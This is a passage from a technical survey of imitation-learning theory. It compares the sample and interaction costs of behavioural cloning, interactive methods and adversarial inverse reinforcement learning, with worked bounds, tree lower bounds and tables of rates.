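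Interaction can help when mistakes are easy to repair. Let μ be the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. μ is as large as H in the hard environment, but it may be small for a driver who can steer back onto the road. Interactive methods lower the loss from order $SH^2/N$ to order $\mu SH/N$, up to logarithms. In *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues prove that this kind of reduction to supervised learning is statistically optimal when μ is bounded.

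### What knowing the environment adds

A learner that knows all the transition probabilities can plan a way back after a mistake. Rajaraman and colleagues designed the MIMIC-MD algorithm for this case. It copies the expert in every state that appears in the first half of the demonstrations. It uses the second half to estimate where the expert's episodes go when they pass through states missing from the first half. It then chooses actions in those states so that its own episodes end up in the same places as often as the expert's.

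By step h, the fraction of episodes that have passed through a missing state is at most of order $Sh/N$. Cloning may lose all the remaining reward in those episodes. MIMIC-MD only has to estimate how they are distributed over the S states, with an error of order $S\sqrt h/N$. Summing over the steps gives a loss of order $SH^{3/2}/N$. At H = 20, this is about 4.5 times smaller than the loss from cloning, ignoring constants.

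In *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) proved that MIMIC-MD can run in polynomial time and that $H^{3/2}$ is the best possible dependence on the horizon when there are at least three states. An example that helps show why is a robot that usually waits in a lobby but has a 1/N chance at each step of reaching a junction. One exit leads to a room where the robot scores 1 point per step for the rest of the episode, and the other to a room where it scores nothing. The expert's choice of exit varies arbitrarily with the step.

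The demonstrations leave out the expert's choice at a constant fraction of the steps. Among those steps, the number at which the expert picked the rewarding room is uncertain by about $\sqrt H$, and each choice affects the reward with probability 1/N. The expert's expected reward at the last step is therefore uncertain by about $\sqrt H/N$, and the total over all steps by about $H^{3/2}/N$. A learner that can't estimate the expert's total to within this amount can't reliably match it either, because a learner that knew how to match the expert could work out the total.

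The expert in this example is not optimal, since an optimal one would choose the room with the reward every time. For this environment, the 2021 paper gives an algorithm whose loss is of order $H\log(NH)/N$ if the expert is optimal. IRL's assumption that the expert pursues a reward well can therefore reduce the number of demonstrations needed when the learner knows the environment. When the learner doesn't know it, the worst-case rate stays at $SH^2/N$ even with an optimal expert. It remains open whether an optimal expert and known transitions always bring the loss down to order $SH/N$. For any one state, the proof technique gives a policy whose chance of reaching that state is within order $1/N$ of the expert's, whatever the horizon, but each state needs a different policy.

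### When cloning avoids the horizon penalty

In the hard environment, each step is a separate learning problem. But most practical policies use the same parameters at every step. A neural network that steers a car, for example, has the same weights at the first second and at the hundredth, so what it learns at one step helps at the others.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse this case. The learner has a list Π of candidate policies and picks the one that minimises the log loss,

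$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{1}{\pi_h(a_h^i\,|\,s_h^i)},$$

where i runs over the demonstrations. This is the candidate under which the expert's recorded actions were most probable. For a deterministic expert on the list, and a total reward between 0 and R per episode, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is at most

$$\frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

H doesn't appear in the formula.

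The proof counts mistakes per episode instead of per step. If the learner and the expert choose the same actions throughout an episode, they earn the same reward, so the loss is at most R times the chance that they disagree at least once. This chance is the same whether we run the expert and check what the learner would have done or the reverse, because an episode without disagreement looks the same in both cases. We can therefore measure the learner's error on the expert's episodes and apply the result to the learner's own episodes, even though the two visit different states after a disagreement.

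Foster and colleagues use a general theorem about maximum likelihood to bound the chance of a disagreement. A simpler argument also works if the list Π of candidates is finite and the expert is deterministic. A candidate that disagrees with the expert in a fraction q of episodes fits all N demonstrations with probability at most $(1-q)^N$. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that fits perfectly disagrees in at most a fraction $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/N$ of episodes. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, that is 1.2% of episodes, regardless of their length.

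This argument works for any loss that leads the learner to a perfect fit, so the log loss isn't essential in this simple case. The improvement comes from counting whole episodes. The log loss matters when the expert randomises or when no candidate fits perfectly.

The horizon disappears under three assumptions:

1. The list contains the expert's policy.
2. The total reward R stays fixed as episodes get longer. If every step can pay 1 point, then R = H and the loss grows linearly with H.
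3. log|Π| doesn't grow with H. For a tabular policy that is the same at every step, log|Π| is S log A. If the policy can differ from step to step, it is HS log A, and with R = H the bound returns to order $SH^2/N$, apart from log A. This is why the result doesn't contradict Rajaraman and colleagues.

If the expert randomises, the number of demonstrations needed still doesn't depend on the horizon under these three assumptions, but the loss may shrink only like $1/\sqrt N$ instead of $1/N$.

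The first assumption is the hardest to defend for human demonstrators. If even the best candidate differs from the expert at a fraction q of steps, the guarantee for ordinary cloning includes an extra loss of order RHq, and Foster and colleagues note that this bound is tight in general. Under the stronger assumption that some candidate closely reproduces the distribution of whole episodes, the extra loss has no factor of the horizon H.

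When each step can earn 1 point, a lower bound of order H/N also holds, even with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, and even if the learner can query the expert, knows the transitions and can repair any mistake while losing only 1 point. So when steps share parameters, interaction with the expert can't improve the rate for every class of policies. It can still help greatly in special cases, such as when the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule but a simple action at the second step corrects any mistake. A learner that interacts needs only a handful of episodes to learn the correction, while one that only has demonstrations must learn the complicated rule.

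In experiments, Foster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate other networks, to satisfy the first assumption, and scaled the rewards to keep R fixed. In a walking simulation, the loss didn't grow with episode length, and in an Atari game it fell slightly. The loss did grow with length in a task where the network had to close open brackets in the right order. In that task, the expert network for longer sequences was also more complex by the researchers' measure, which breaks the third assumption.

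### Experts who randomise or make mistakes

For an expert who randomises, the rate depends on how much their choices affect the outcome. Foster and colleagues measure this by

$$\sigma^2=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\big[(Q_h(s_h,a_h)-V_h(s_h))^2\big],$$

the sum of the squared advantages of the actions the expert takes. The loss is then at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log|\Pi|}{N}}+\frac{R\log|\Pi|}{N},$$

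leaving out logarithms of N and δ. Since σ can be as large as R, long episodes that pay at every step may require on the order of $H^2\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations, even if the expert behaves the same way at every step. A matching lower bound shows that the dependence on σ is unavoidable. If no single action gains or loses more than a constant amount, σ² is at most of order H, and the requirement falls to order $H\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$.

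An optimal expert who randomises only between equally good actions has σ = 0, so the faster 1/N rate returns. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) states in its summary of known rates that the square-root rate is unavoidable if the expert may be suboptimal.

This seems to conflict with a result of Rajaraman and colleagues, who proved that copying the observed frequencies gives an expected loss of order $SH^2\log N/N$ for any expert, without a square root. Their bound is on the average loss over datasets, which can be smaller than the loss from a single one. Suppose an expert picks a good and a bad action equally often, and the learner copies the frequencies from 100 choices. Its frequency for the good action will typically be off by 5 percentage points, but it is as likely to be too high as too low. The resulting gains and losses cancel when averaged over many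 datasets, but a learner with a single dataset can easily end up worse than the expert by an amount of order $1/\sqrt N$.

*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) extends the lower bounds to learners that also explore. These learners still need at least on the order of $\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations, as in the analysis by Foster and colleagues. The paper adds a lower bound on the number of interactions. This bound grows with the number of possible transition models but contains the factor $e^{-N}$, where $N$ is the number of demonstrations. The factor is already about one in 500 million with 20 demonstrations, so the bound matters only when demonstrations are extremely scarce.

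Noise is a more serious problem when the goal is to match what the expert intended. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) studies experts whose actions are corrupted at a rate η per step. Any method that uses only recorded demonstrations has a worst-case penalty that grows exponentially with the horizon $H$. The paper's upper bound has a factor of about $(1-\eta)^{-H}$, the inverse of the chance that an episode contains no corrupted action. With η = 10%, the factor is about 8 for 20 steps and 38,000 for 100 steps. A learner that only has to reproduce the expert's noisy behaviour avoids this penalty. As an alternative, the paper analyses on-policy distillation, in which the learner acts and gets the expert's feedback on the states it reaches.

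### How much less a policy needs than the feasible set

The table gives the rates, in episodes, for tabular problems in which each step can earn 1 point. It omits constants and logarithms, and its numbers use S = 100, A = 4, H = 20 and ε = 0.1.

| Target | Rate | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Match a deterministic expert whose policy is the same at every step | $SH/\varepsilon$ | 20,000 |
| Match a deterministic expert, transitions known | $SH^{3/2}/\varepsilon$ | 89,000 |
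| Match a deterministic expert | $SH^2/\varepsilon$ | 400,000 |
| Match a randomising expert whose policy is the same at every step, worst case | $SH^2/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 million |
| Find a good policy for a known reward | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ | 320 million |
| Recover the feasible rewards for all hypotheses by exploring | $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | 640 billion |

Matching a deterministic expert takes far fewer episodes than recovering the feasible rewards because the learner doesn't have to estimate any transition probabilities. It can copy the expert's action without knowing how often that action works or where the alternatives lead. The feasible set that Metelli and colleagues study depends on those probabilities, and estimating them accounts for the factor of $1/\varepsilon^2$. In this example, even a learner that knows the true reward needs about 800 times as many episodes as one that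 can watch a deterministic expert.

This advantage is largest when the expert is deterministic, the candidate policies include the expert's, and the learner will work in the expert's environment. It shrinks when the expert is suboptimal and randomises.

The ranking can also reverse if the expert's time is the scarce resource. In the example, 400,000 demonstrations contain 8 million expert actions, most of them in common states where earlier demonstrations already show what to do. If a simulator could place the expert in any state at any step, 2,000 expert actions would completely reveal a deterministic policy. The learner could then copy the expert without error and would need no more expert data to recover the feasible set.

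## Why does matching the expert through a game inherit the cost of exploration?

A learner that clones the expert never acts during training, so it doesn't see where its mistakes lead until it is deployed. Many IRL methods avoid this by letting the learner act, comparing its episodes with the expert's, and correcting the differences. In the worst case, the number of interactions with the environment this requires grows exponentially with the episode length H, even in an environment where cloning needs only one demonstration.

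### The imitation game

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, describe this family of methods as a game. A policy player picks a policy π from a set Π. A reward player picks a reward f from a set $\mathcal{F}$, with values between −1 and 1, and looks for one under which the expert scores better than π. With J(π, f) for the average total reward that π collects per episode under f, the game is

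$$\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\;J(\pi^E,f)-J(\pi,f).$$

The game is zero-sum, because whatever one player gains, the other loses. Suppose the robot in the three-room building moves left at every step, while the expert moves right. The reward player can give 1 to everything the expert does and −1 to everything the robot does, which makes the gap 6, the largest possible in three steps. Once the robot also moves right at every step, the gap is zero under every reward.

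The analysis assumes that the true reward r belongs to $\mathcal{F}$ and the expert's policy belongs to Π. The policy player can then always reduce the gap to zero by playing the expert's policy. If it reduces the largest gap to 0.5, its policy is at most 0.5 worse than the expert's under the true reward, because r is one of the rewards the reward player could have chosen. The rewards that come up during the game needn't belong to the feasible set, because the expert may not be optimal under them.

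Swamy and colleagues also assume that $\mathcal{F}$ contains −f whenever it contains f. A policy that beats the expert under f then loses to the expert under −f, so the best a policy can do in the game is match the expert. Syed and Schapire's earlier version of the game, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, doesn't assume this symmetry. The user specifies in advance which features are good, and the reward player can't give them negative weights. A policy that improves on the expert in every feature then beats the expert under every reward the game allows.

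In return for its interactions, the learner gets a training error that includes the consequences of its mistakes. Suppose it takes a fatal wrong action at the first step with probability q and copies the expert otherwise. It loses about qH points per episode. In the game, the reward player can penalise every step after the mistake, so the average gap per step is about q, and the loss is H times that. Cloning's training error counts only the wrong action, which averages q/H per step, so the loss is H² times the training error, the compounding described in the previous section. Swamy and colleagues prove in general that a learner with training error ε in the game loses at most on the order of εH. The policy in the example loses the same amount under either measure, so the better rate doesn't mean that an error of ε is as easy to reach in the game as in cloning.

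### Primal and dual IRL

There are usually far too many policies to solve the game all at once, so the players take turns over N rounds. A player can respond to the opponent's last move in two ways.

A best response is the choice that does best against the other player's move. If both players always chose best responses, the game could cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

A no-regret algorithm takes the whole history into account. If a player has made the choices $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and suffered the losses $\ell_1(x_1),\dots,\ell_N(x_N)$, its regret is

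$$\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(x_i)-\min_x\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_i(x),$$

the extra loss compared with the best single choice in hindsight. An algorithm is no-regret if this number divided by N goes to zero, whatever the opponent does. A common way to achieve this is to pick whatever would have done best so far, with an added term that prevents abrupt changes. One no-regret player is enough to make the average over the rounds approach a solution.

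In **dual IRL**, the reward player has the no-regret algorithm. Each round has two steps:

1. Choose the reward $f_i$ with the largest average gap between the expert and all the policies so far, adjusted by the term that prevents abrupt changes.
2. Choose the policy $\pi_{i+1}$ with the highest value under $f_i$.

In **primal IRL**, the policy player has it:

1. Choose the policy $\pi_i$ with the highest value under the average of all the rewards so far, plus a bonus for randomness.
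2. Choose the reward $f_{i+1}$ with the largest gap between the expert and $\pi_i$.

The learner returns either a random mixture of its policies or the one that does best in a validation test. Maximum-entropy IRL is a dual method, and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a neural network to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's, is a primal one. Syed and Schapire's algorithm is dual by the definitions in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023), because it updates the reward with a no-regret rule and computes a nearly optimal policy in every round. The paper nevertheless lists it as primal.

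Step 2 of dual IRL is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with $f_i$ as the reward. Step 1 of primal IRL may look easier because the average changes only slightly from round to round. But a policy's value is linear in the reward, so

$$\frac1i\sum_{j=1}^{i}J(\pi,f_j)=J\Big(\pi,\;\frac1i\sum_{j=1}^{i}f_j\Big).$$

The average of the past rewards is itself a reward function, and the policy player has to find the best policy for it. Both versions therefore solve a full reinforcement learning problem in every round.

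In practice, GAIL and similar methods only improve the policy a little in each round. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) explains why exploration is still difficult. Even if the reward player chose the true reward every time, the small improvements would eventually have to add up to an optimal policy for that reward, and finding that policy may require extensive exploration. A learner that has never reached a rewarded state also can't tell which changes would improve its policy, because all its episodes score the same.

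### A tree with one rewarded leaf

Theorem 3.1 in the 2023 paper by Swamy and colleagues shows that, for some problem, both primal and dual IRL need at least on the order of $A^H$ interactions to return a policy that loses less than half of the best possible value.

The environment is a tree with deterministic moves. The agent starts at the root, chooses one of $A$ branches at each of $H$ steps, and ends at one of $A^H$ leaves. The expert always takes the leftmost branch. Each reward function in $\mathcal{F}$ is 1 at a single leaf and 0 everywhere else. The true reward is 1 at the leftmost leaf, so a good enough policy must follow the one path that leads there.

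In dual IRL, the policy player starts each round with a new reward and has to search for the leaf that pays. If all the leaves are equally likely, an episode that ends at the wrong leaf rules out that leaf and reveals nothing about the rest. After n episodes, the learner has found the right leaf with probability at most $n/A^H$. If it hasn't, it can only guess, which brings its total chance of success to at most

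$$\frac{n+1}{A^H}.$$

To succeed 90% of the time, the learner needs at least $0.9A^H-1$ episodes. Choosing actions at random doesn't lower this bound, because a policy must reach the right leaf more than half the time to earn more than half a point on average, and it can do that for only one leaf.

In primal IRL, the average of several rewards may be positive at several leaves. But it is higher at a leaf that the reward player has chosen more often, so the learner still has to search the tree to find the best leaf.

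With A = 4 and H = 20, the tree has about $1.1\times10^{12}$ leaves. A simulator that runs a million episodes a second would need 11 days for the required search. With H = 40, it would need about 34 billion years.

The search argument is standard in reinforcement learning. *Bilinear Classes* (2021) cites the same result for binary trees, where any algorithm needs on the order of $2^H$ samples to get within 0.5 of the best value with probability 0.9. Noise makes the search longer. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (2016) gives a problem where the right sequence of actions earns 1 point with probability 1/2 + ε and every other sequence earns it with probability 1/2. The learner faces the equivalent of $A^H$ slot machines, one of them slightly better than the others, and needs on the order of $A^H/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

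The published proof uses only rewards that are zero or positive, although the game is supposed to contain −f for every f. If we add the negative rewards, the reward player in primal IRL has another best response to a wrong path, putting −1 on the leaf where that path ended. The learner can then avoid that leaf by going to any other, so a round may take only one episode. But each round may rule out only one leaf, so the total number of episodes is still exponential in the worst case.

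### What the bound does and doesn't cover

The theorem applies to these two algorithms when they use a general-purpose reinforcement learning method. Behavioural cloning solves the tree with one demonstration, which contains all 20 correct actions, so the theorem doesn't imply that imitation itself is hard.

Swamy and colleagues had already used a tree to explain the difference in 2021. A learner that matches total rewards has to choose among $A^H$ whole paths. A learner that matches the expert's actions in the expert's states chooses among $A$ branches at each of $H$ levels, for a total of $AH = 80$ options instead of a trillion.

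The demonstration would be enough even if it showed only the states and not the actions. At each level, the learner could try the branches until one led to the expert's next state. With 4 branches, it would make at most 3 wrong turns per level, or 60 in all, and each wrong turn would use up one episode.

The policy player searches the tree because the algorithm uses the demonstration only to choose rewards. Its reinforcement learning method receives a reward function and looks for the best policy from scratch. Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that adding the expert's transitions to the data from which that method learns may not stop the search, since a standard algorithm will still try the other paths to find out whether they give more reward. In the theorem's tree, a learner that was given the fact that no path can yield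 more than 1 point could stop as soon as it received the demonstration. In general it can't, because the reward player may have put a higher reward somewhere the expert never goes.

Adding the expert's data did help in their experiments on four simulated movement tasks. The average run reached 90% of the expert's score after 140, 299, 207 and 165 rounds of 5,000 steps each. Without that data, it took 331 rounds in the second task and didn't reach that score in the other three before training ended. These tasks give the learner feedback throughout an episode, so they are much easier to explore than the tree. Wu and colleagues go further and assign low values to actions missing from the data, which is the same kind of pessimism RLP uses for a fixed dataset. On the tree, such a learner goes left without trying the other paths.

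The exponential bound is consistent with the earlier bounds for exploration, which are polynomial in the number of states S. A tree with 4 branches and 20 levels has about $1.5\times10^{12}$ states, so a bound proportional to S is exponential in H. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) builds its hardest tabular problems from a similar tree, which gives the learner the equivalent of about HSA slot machines. One of them is slightly better than the rest, like the single bent coin in the lower bound for simulators. In both cases, the search is long because the learner has many separate places to check.

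The theorem is weak with only 100 states, because they can fit a full tree with 4 branches per node only to three levels below the root, which gives 64 leaves.

The number of states is often enormous in practice, for instance when the learner uses camera images. Such learners rely on similar states having similar values, but in the tree, visiting one leaf reveals nothing about its neighbours. Some kinds of similarity are too weak to help. *Bilinear Classes* proves that the exponential bound for the two-branch tree still holds when the learner has a set of candidate value functions that is Bellman complete, meaning that updating any candidate with the Bellman equation gives another function in the set. It gets polynomial bounds by also limiting how much new information the states can keep providing.

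### Does a learner that remembers the tree pay only once?

The lower-bound proof treats every round of dual IRL as a new problem, although only the reward changes between rounds. A learner can therefore search the whole tree once, record where every branch leads, and then plan for any later reward without running another episode. This is reward-free exploration, which Zhao and colleagues also use in RLE.

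Over N rounds, memory can therefore reduce the cost from about $N A^H$ episodes to $A^H$. The saving could be large in a long game. For a reward player that uses multiplicative weights, the no-regret rule in Syed and Schapire's algorithm, the standard guarantee for k candidate rewards brings the average regret below 0.5 after about

$$\frac{2\log k}{0.5^2}$$

rounds. With one candidate per leaf at H = 20, that is about 220 rounds.

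In the theorem's tree, though, memory hardly helps, because the game ends after one search. Suppose the learner's first policy takes any path other than the expert's. In dual IRL, the reward with the largest gap is earned at the leftmost leaf, and the best response to it is the expert's path. Finding that path ends the game, but it takes about a trillion episodes. Ren and colleagues conclude that in adversarial IRL generally, the learner may have to solve a hard exploration problem "at least once". Optimistic exploration, which directs the learner to places it hasn't tried, doesn't help in this tree either, because it has no basis for choosing among a trillion leaves.

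### Starting from the expert's states

A learner that can start its episodes in states from the demonstrations avoids the search. In MMDP (Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming), one of the 2023 algorithms by Swamy and colleagues, the learner first practises in states that the expert visits at the last step. It then moves back one step at a time and keeps its later choices fixed, so each of the H rounds involves only one decision. A round needs at most on the order of $H^3A^2\log(|\Pi||\mathcal{F}|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ single interactions to reduce its training error to ε. But one early mistake can take the learner to states where it has never practised, so an average training error of $\bar\varepsilon$ can lead to a loss of up to $\bar\varepsilon H^2$ per episode. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.5 at H = 20, the training error must be at most 1/800. With A = 4, δ = 0.05 and constants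 left out, the bound for all the rounds together is then about $10^{14}$ interactions, which is more than the $2\times10^{13}$ it takes to visit every leaf of the tree. At H = 40, the bound is about $5\times10^{16}$, compared with $5\times10^{25}$ for visiting every leaf. The bound is also very loose for this tree, where at H = 20 it would be enough to try 4 branches in each of the expert's 20 states. The main obstacle is that most robots, unlike most simulators, can't start an episode in any state they choose. Wu and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to do a backflip, which would have to start in mid-air.

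### Why a response as good as the expert's is enough

Dual IRL can use restarts, even though the best policy for $f_i$ may visit entirely different states from the expert. Restarts help the learner find policies that visit much the same states as the expert, and the proof that dual IRL works never needs the best policy for $f_i$. Swamy and colleagues mention that an earlier draft of their paper wrongly concluded that dual methods couldn't use restarts.

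Suppose that in every round the learner's policy scores within α of the expert under the current reward, so that $J(\pi^E,f_i)-J(\pi_i,f_i)\le\alpha$. Let $\bar\pi$ be the mixture of all N policies and $\text{Reg}_N$ the regret of the reward player. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
J(\pi^E,r)-J(\bar\pi,r)
&\le\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big[J(\pi^E,f)-J(\pi_i,f)\big]\\
&\le\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big[J(\pi^E,f_i)-J(\pi_i,f_i)\big]+\frac{\text{Reg}_N}{N}\\
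&\le\alpha+\frac{\text{Reg}_N}{N}.
\end{aligned}$$

The top line holds because r is one of the rewards in $\mathcal{F}$. The reward player's no-regret guarantee lets us replace the best reward in hindsight with the rewards it chose, if we add the average regret. On those rewards, the learner is never more than α behind the expert. As N grows, the average regret goes to zero, leaving only α in the bound.

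The expert's own policy would make α zero, even if it is not optimal under any of the rewards. Ren and colleagues weaken the condition further by requiring the learner to stay within α of the expert only on average over the rounds.

In the tree, suppose the current reward gives 0.5 at the expert's leaf and 1 at some other leaf. A learner that goes left has already matched the expert and can end the round. A standard algorithm would search up to a trillion leaves for the extra half point. That half point doesn't improve the guarantee, because the reward player chose where to put it and may well move it in the next round. And if $\mathcal{F}$ contains −f for every f, the largest average gap can't fall below zero. Optimizing for such rewards can also make training unstable, because the best policy may change completely between rounds.

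Ren and colleagues use this freedom in two algorithms that don't need restarts in the real environment. HyPE trains the policy on a mixture of the expert's transitions and the learner's own. With M training steps per round, α is of order $H^2/\sqrt M$ if the candidate value functions are Bellman complete and the environment has a suitable low-dimensional structure. HyPER uses the same mixture to learn a model of the environment and restarts the learner in the expert's states inside that model. Its guarantee includes an error of order $H^2$ times the square root of the average modelling regret, so it suits environments that are easy to model.

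They tested both on a task where a simulated four-legged robot must find its way through a large maze. This task resembles the tree more than the usual movement tasks do, since a robot that explores badly may never reach the goal. The earlier interactive methods all scored zero, including one with restarts, while cloning reached the goal some of the time. HyPE scored above zero but needed restarts in the maze itself to beat cloning. HyPER beat cloning without them, and matched cloning's score with about a tenth of the interactions that HyPE with restarts needed. The restart method had done well on similar mazes in the 2023 paper, but according to Ren and colleagues, those runs had also trained on the expert's data.

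## Can deliberate exploration keep the cost of imitation polynomial?

If the environment has few states or can be described by a few features, several algorithms that explore deliberately match the expert after a number of episodes polynomial in S, A, H and 1/ε. They send the learner to states it knows little about, and they need neither a simulator nor restarts in the expert's states. The number of episodes is still very large, and in the worst case this exploration only slightly reduces the number of demonstrations needed.

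### Regret against the expert

Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, judge a learner by how well it does while it is still learning, which matters for a car that practises on real roads. If the learner plays policy $\pi_k$ in episode k, its regret against the expert after K episodes is

$$\text{Reg}(K)=\max_{f}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J(\pi^E,f)-J(\pi_k,f)\big],$$

where J(π, f) is again the average total reward per episode and f pays between 0 and 1 at each step. (They use costs instead of rewards, which only changes the signs.) If the robot in the three-room building moves left throughout its first ten episodes and copies the expert from then on, its regret is 30, however long it continues.

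Dividing the regret by K gives the worst-case loss of a policy drawn at random from those the learner has played. If the regret grows like $\sqrt K$, this loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$.

### Optimism

The reward player changes the reward after every episode, so the policy player's objective keeps shifting. The learner always knows the current reward, because the algorithm computes it, but doesn't know which states its actions lead to.

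Optimistic algorithms deal with this by adding a bonus to the reward for poorly known actions. Shani and colleagues use

$$b_h(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{4H^2S\,L}{n}},\qquad L=\log\frac{3H^2SAK}{\delta},$$

where n is the number of times the learner has taken action a in state s at step h. If the place turns out to be good, the learner has gained something. If it doesn't, the learner has at least collected data there, and the bonus shrinks. With K = 100,000 and δ = 0.05 in the three-room building, the bonus for a move stays above 3, the most that a whole episode can pay, until the robot has made that move about 235 times.

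### Online Apprenticeship Learning, step by step

The algorithm, OAL for short, does the following in each episode:

1. Run the current policy once and update the estimated transition probabilities.
2. Use the estimates to work out how often the policy visits each state and action at each step.
3. Compute the policy's Q-values under the current reward plus the bonuses, working backwards from the last step and capping values that are impossibly high.
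4. Multiply the probability of each action by $e^{tQ}$, where t is a small step size, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
5. Raise the reward where the expert goes more often than the learner, lower it where the learner goes more often, and keep it between 0 and 1.

Primal and dual IRL solve a full reinforcement learning problem in every round. OAL only evaluates its policy and improves it slightly, so a round takes one episode.

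With N demonstrations, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{H^4S^2AK}+K\sqrt{\frac{H^3SA}{N}},$$

ignoring logarithms. The proof splits it into the regret of the policy player, the regret of the reward player, and 2K times the largest error in the estimated value of the expert. More practice reduces the average of the two regrets, but only more demonstrations reduce the last part.

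The interaction term comes from adding up the bonuses. The policy player's regret is at most of the order of the total bonus along its episodes, plus a smaller term from the gradual updates. At each step h, the K visits are spread over SA state-action pairs, so the sum of $1/\sqrt n$ over the visits is at most about $2\sqrt{SAK}$. Each bonus is about $H\sqrt S/\sqrt n$, so the total over all H steps is of order $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$, which is the first term of the bound.

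### How many episodes that means

To bring both parts of the average loss down to order ε, OAL needs

$$K\approx\frac{H^4S^2A}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ episodes of its own and}\quad N\approx\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ demonstrations},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. In the three-room building with ε = 0.3, that is 16,200 episodes and 1,800 demonstrations. Cloning needs one demonstration and no practice.

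The proof requires more demonstrations than necessary because it bounds the error in an episode's total reward over all HSA entries of the reward at once. We can instead treat each step separately. A deterministic expert uses at most S state-action pairs per step, so we can estimate their frequencies from N demonstrations with a total error of about $\sqrt{S/N}$. Summing this error over H steps gives a requirement of $H^2S/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Adversarial Imitation Learning with Known and Unknown Transitions* (Xu, 2021) gives the same rate as the best earlier bound for adversarial methods.

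With S = 100, A = 4, H = 20 and ε = 0.1, this change reduces the requirement from 320 million demonstrations to 4 million. Cloning a deterministic expert takes only 400,000. A learner that matches visit frequencies needs more because it also matches their random errors. If the door stuck unusually often during the demonstrations, OAL fits its policy to that too.

### Does an imitator need to explore?

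Abbeel and Ng argued in 2005 that imitation doesn't need deliberate exploration, since the expert's own episodes show how the environment behaves wherever the expert goes. According to Shani and colleagues, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee requires on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ demonstrations and $1/\varepsilon^5$ interactions. Making ε ten times smaller therefore takes 1,000 times as many demonstrations and 100,000 times as many interactions, compared with 100 times as many of each for OAL. When there are few demonstrations, they don't show enough of the environment, even along the expert's usual routes.

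Shani and colleagues tested this in a small tabular environment by running OAL with and without the bonus. Averaged over 400 runs, regret was lower with the bonus for every number of demonstrations they tried. It was also lower when they first estimated the transitions from the expert's data. Starting from a cloned policy helped too. With plenty of demonstrations, cloning was enough.

They also built a neural-network version and ran it on simulated movement tasks with 10 demonstrations each, where it did at least as well as GAIL. Their description of this version includes no exploration bonus, so the results don't test the part of the algorithm that the theorem depends on.

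### Exploring first and imitating afterwards

OAL explores and imitates at the same time. *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead connects adversarial imitation to reward-free exploration. A learner that has explored well enough to predict the value of every policy under every reward can run adversarial imitation entirely inside its model. If those predictions are within ε of the true values, they add at most ε of error to the estimated gap between the expert and the learner. The rest of the error comes from estimating the expert's value from the demonstrations.

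Their algorithm, MB-TAIL, handles deterministic experts. It needs on the order of $H^{3/2}S/\varepsilon$ demonstrations, the same as Xu's 2021 method for a learner that knows the transitions. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* lists the number of interactions in a table that rescales rewards. Undoing the rescaling gives $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. (The paper's text has 1/ε in place of $1/\varepsilon^2$, but the table agrees with the known cost of reward-free exploration.)

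The numbers in brackets below are for S = 100, A = 4, H = 20 and ε = 0.1.

| Method | Demonstrations | Learner's own episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, deterministic expert | $SH^2/\varepsilon$ (400,000) | none |
| OAL, published bound | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ (320 million) | $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ (640 billion) |
| MB-TAIL, deterministic expert | $H^{3/2}S/\varepsilon$ (89,000) | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ (32 billion) |

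MB-TAIL needs 311,000 fewer demonstrations than cloning but takes 32 billion episodes of practice, or about 100,000 episodes for each demonstration saved. In general this ratio is about HSA/ε, so it increases as the environment grows. This much practice may be acceptable in a fast simulator, but not on a physical robot.

### When practice is a much better bargain

These are worst-case rates, and some environments are much easier. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) studies a class of problems with bad states that the learner can't leave. It proves that an adversarial method called TV-AIL loses at most 1 point per episode on these problems, regardless of the horizon or the number of states. The expert never visits the bad states, so the method tends to avoid any action that might lead to one.

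The hardest environment for cloning also has a bad state of this kind. With 10,000 demonstrations and the values of S, A and H above, cloning loses about 0.56 points per episode there. The lower bound for that environment doesn't cover a learner that also practises on its own for many more episodes.

Suppose the learner runs 100,000 such episodes and tries a new action each time it reaches a state absent from the demonstrations. One trial shows whether an action leads to the bad state. Afterwards the learner almost always knows the right action, except at the last step, where no next state follows to reveal a mistake. Its loss falls below 0.004 points. Cloning would need about 60,000 demonstrations to do as well, so here two practice episodes replace one demonstration.

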